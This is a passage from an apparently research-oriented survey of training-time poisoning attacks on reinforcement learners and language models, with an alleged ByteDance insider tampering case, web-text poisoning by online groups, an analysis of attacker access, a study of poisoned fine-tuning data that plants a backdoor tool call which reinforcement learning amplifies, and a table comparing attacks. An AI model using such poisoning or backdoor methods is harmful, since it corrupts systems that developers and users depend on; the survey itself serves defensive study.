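The nearest case involves an insider at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had confirmed firing an employee who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model. Posts on Chinese social media described an intern who injected code and altered parameters on the company's computers. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages. It claimed that the intern had tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 because of dissatisfaction with how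 the company allocated resources, and that its official projects were unaffected. These are allegations, and neither report mentions reinforcement learning.

Outsiders also try to poison language models, but through web text. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, which has 46,000 followers. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. They may not have changed a model's training, because a search summary can pick up a false claim directly from a web page.

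### Who has the access that attacks require

ChatGPT's users can influence its reward through their votes, but each sees only their own conversations and can't tell when or how a vote enters training. Hillel and colleagues' experiments with poisoned votes give the attacker about the same access, but in their main test the attacker cast a tenth of all the votes. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much weight votes carried in the reward or how it filters them, so it is hard to judge what a group of users could achieve.

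Paid raters have more influence. Rando and Tramèr's attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons. If raters share the work equally, five on a team of 100 would have to collude to poison that many, while one would be enough on a team of 20.

Most attacks on offline learners require an attacker who can read and alter every row of the dataset. A dataset supplier can do this before the buyer sees the data, but may not know which algorithm the buyer will use or what other data the buyer will add. Suppliers of partly trained models have a similar opportunity. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security study, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

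A simulator's developer has enough access to carry out Rathbun and colleagues' Daze attack. Xu thinks third parties are more likely to gain access to a training environment's physical settings, such as friction, air resistance and the slope of the ground, than to any other part of it.

In the strongest results, the attacker reads the learner's Q-table or rewrites its stored experience. Insiders and contractors with access to the training code come closest to this attacker. But someone with that much access could often edit the finished policy instead, as Vyas and colleagues did with Atari agents. Poisoning would make sense for an insider mainly if it were harder to detect or trace than editing the policy.

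### Must the attacker know everything?

Xu argues that an "omnipotent" attacker, who knows the learner and its environment and can change the learner's rewards or memory, is unrealistic and poses little threat to real systems. This is a fair objection to using the white-box results to predict attacks on real systems.

Later attacks need less knowledge. In one of Xu's experiments, the attacker knew the environment but not the victim's algorithm. It practised on a substitute learner, and the resulting attack also worked on victims with different algorithms. In *Spiking Pitch Black*, another chapter of the thesis, the attacker had neither the victim's algorithm nor a model of the environment.

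*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker who poisons the examples used in supervised fine-tuning and doesn't interfere with the reinforcement learning that follows. The poisoned examples teach the model to call an outside tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the model rarely calls the tool, and the attack succeeds at most 0.2% of the time. But the tool gives correct answers, so calling it earns more reward than the model's own attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the model call it more often.

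In tests on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others. Answers from the attacker's tool could also leave the model with lasting biases, such as a preference for a brand, that appeared even when it didn't call the tool after training. Zhang tried using language models as auditors, but only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real. The attack works only if the developer uses the poisoned examples and lets the model reach the attacker's tool during training.

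These results answer the objection about knowledge better than the one about access. Liu and Lai's mixed attack, for example, requires little knowledge but extensive access. Attacks through votes or added data, which best fit the access an outsider has, have experimental support but no general guarantee of success.

### The main attacks compared

Two surveys provide a partial check on the table's coverage. Xu reviews twelve training-time attacks from 2017 to 2021, seven of which appear in the table below. The other five include an attack by Han and colleagues that flipped the rewards of agents managing a computer network, and attacks by Bai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues that placed obstacles in the maps where agents learned to find a path. Demontis and colleagues sort more than 50 papers on attacks and defences partly by the attacker's goal. They list three goals for attacks that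 change what an agent learns: making it learn a target policy, making it learn a target policy for certain observations only, and planting a backdoor. The table has examples of each. Both surveys predate the attacks on language models, so they can't show whether the table is missing any of those.

In the table, T is the length of training, and "none" leaves aside basic facts such as which actions exist.

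| Study | Channel | Knowledge of environment | Knowledge of learner | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, 2017 | Observations | Image format, reward function | How often it refreshes its target network | Small changes to any number of frames | Simulation |
| Jun and colleagues | Bandit rewards | None at the start | ε-greedy or UCB | Order log T, or √(log T) against UCB if T is known | Proof, simulation |
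| Ma and colleagues, 2019 | Stored rewards | The learner's dataset | How it builds its model | Smallest change that works | Proof, simulation |
| Huang and Zhu | Costs | Full, to find the smallest change | Q-learning | At least (1 − β)D on some cost | Proof, worked example |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Rewards or transitions | Full | Low regret | Average change per step falls towards zero | Proof, simulation |
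| Zhang and colleagues | Rewards | Full | Algorithm and current Q-table | Up to 1 per reward in a five-state chain | Proof, simulation |
| Sun and colleagues | Batches of experience | None | Update rule | A limited number of updates | Simulation |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | Rewards | None at the start | Reliably finds near-optimal policies | Order log L of L learners used for exploration | Proof |
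| Liu and Lai, 2021 | Actions | None at the start | Low dynamic regret, or UCB-H | Order log T swaps against UCB-H | Proof, simulation |
| Rangi and colleagues | Rewards and actions | None | Regret of order √T | Order √T | Proof |
| Xu, Zeng and Singh | Rewards | None | None | 1% of rewards, by up to 25 each, in Hopper | Simulation |
| Xu, Qu and Rabinovich | Physical conditions | Practice in the environment | None | 300 to 800 practice episodes | Simulation |
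| Hu and colleagues | Stored next states | Clean data | Architecture, starting weights, training rule | 10% of 5,000 new rows | Simulation |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Stored rewards of several learners | The dataset | Never choose dominated actions | Exponential in the number of learners at worst | Proof |
| Liu and Lai, 2023 | Rewards and actions of several learners | None | Low regret | Proportional to the number of learners and their regret | Proof, simulation |
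| Mohammadi and colleagues | A partner's behaviour | Full, or practice in the environment | Finds its best response | Shift in the partner's action probabilities | Proof, simulation |
| Fang and colleagues | One team member's policy | A simulator | The trained team | 2% to 5% of retraining episodes | Simulation |
| Rathbun and colleagues, SleeperNets | Observations and stored rewards | Finished episodes | Control of training | 0.005% to 0.5% of observations | Proof, simulation |
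| Rathbun and colleagues, Daze | Simulated states and actions | The simulator | None | 0.3% to 1% of observations | Proof, simulation, two physical robots |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and preference labels | Some prompts | None | About 5% of comparisons | Language-model experiment |
| Hillel and colleagues | User votes | The attacker's own prompts | The model's replies | 200 of 2,000 votes | Language-model experiment |
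| Guo, Shi and colleagues | Added tasks | Correct answers to the tasks | None, but tests on other models | 200 tasks | Language-model experiment |
| Zhang | Fine-tuning data and an outside tool | Enough to answer the tasks | Can call tools | No change to the reinforcement learning | Language-model experiment |
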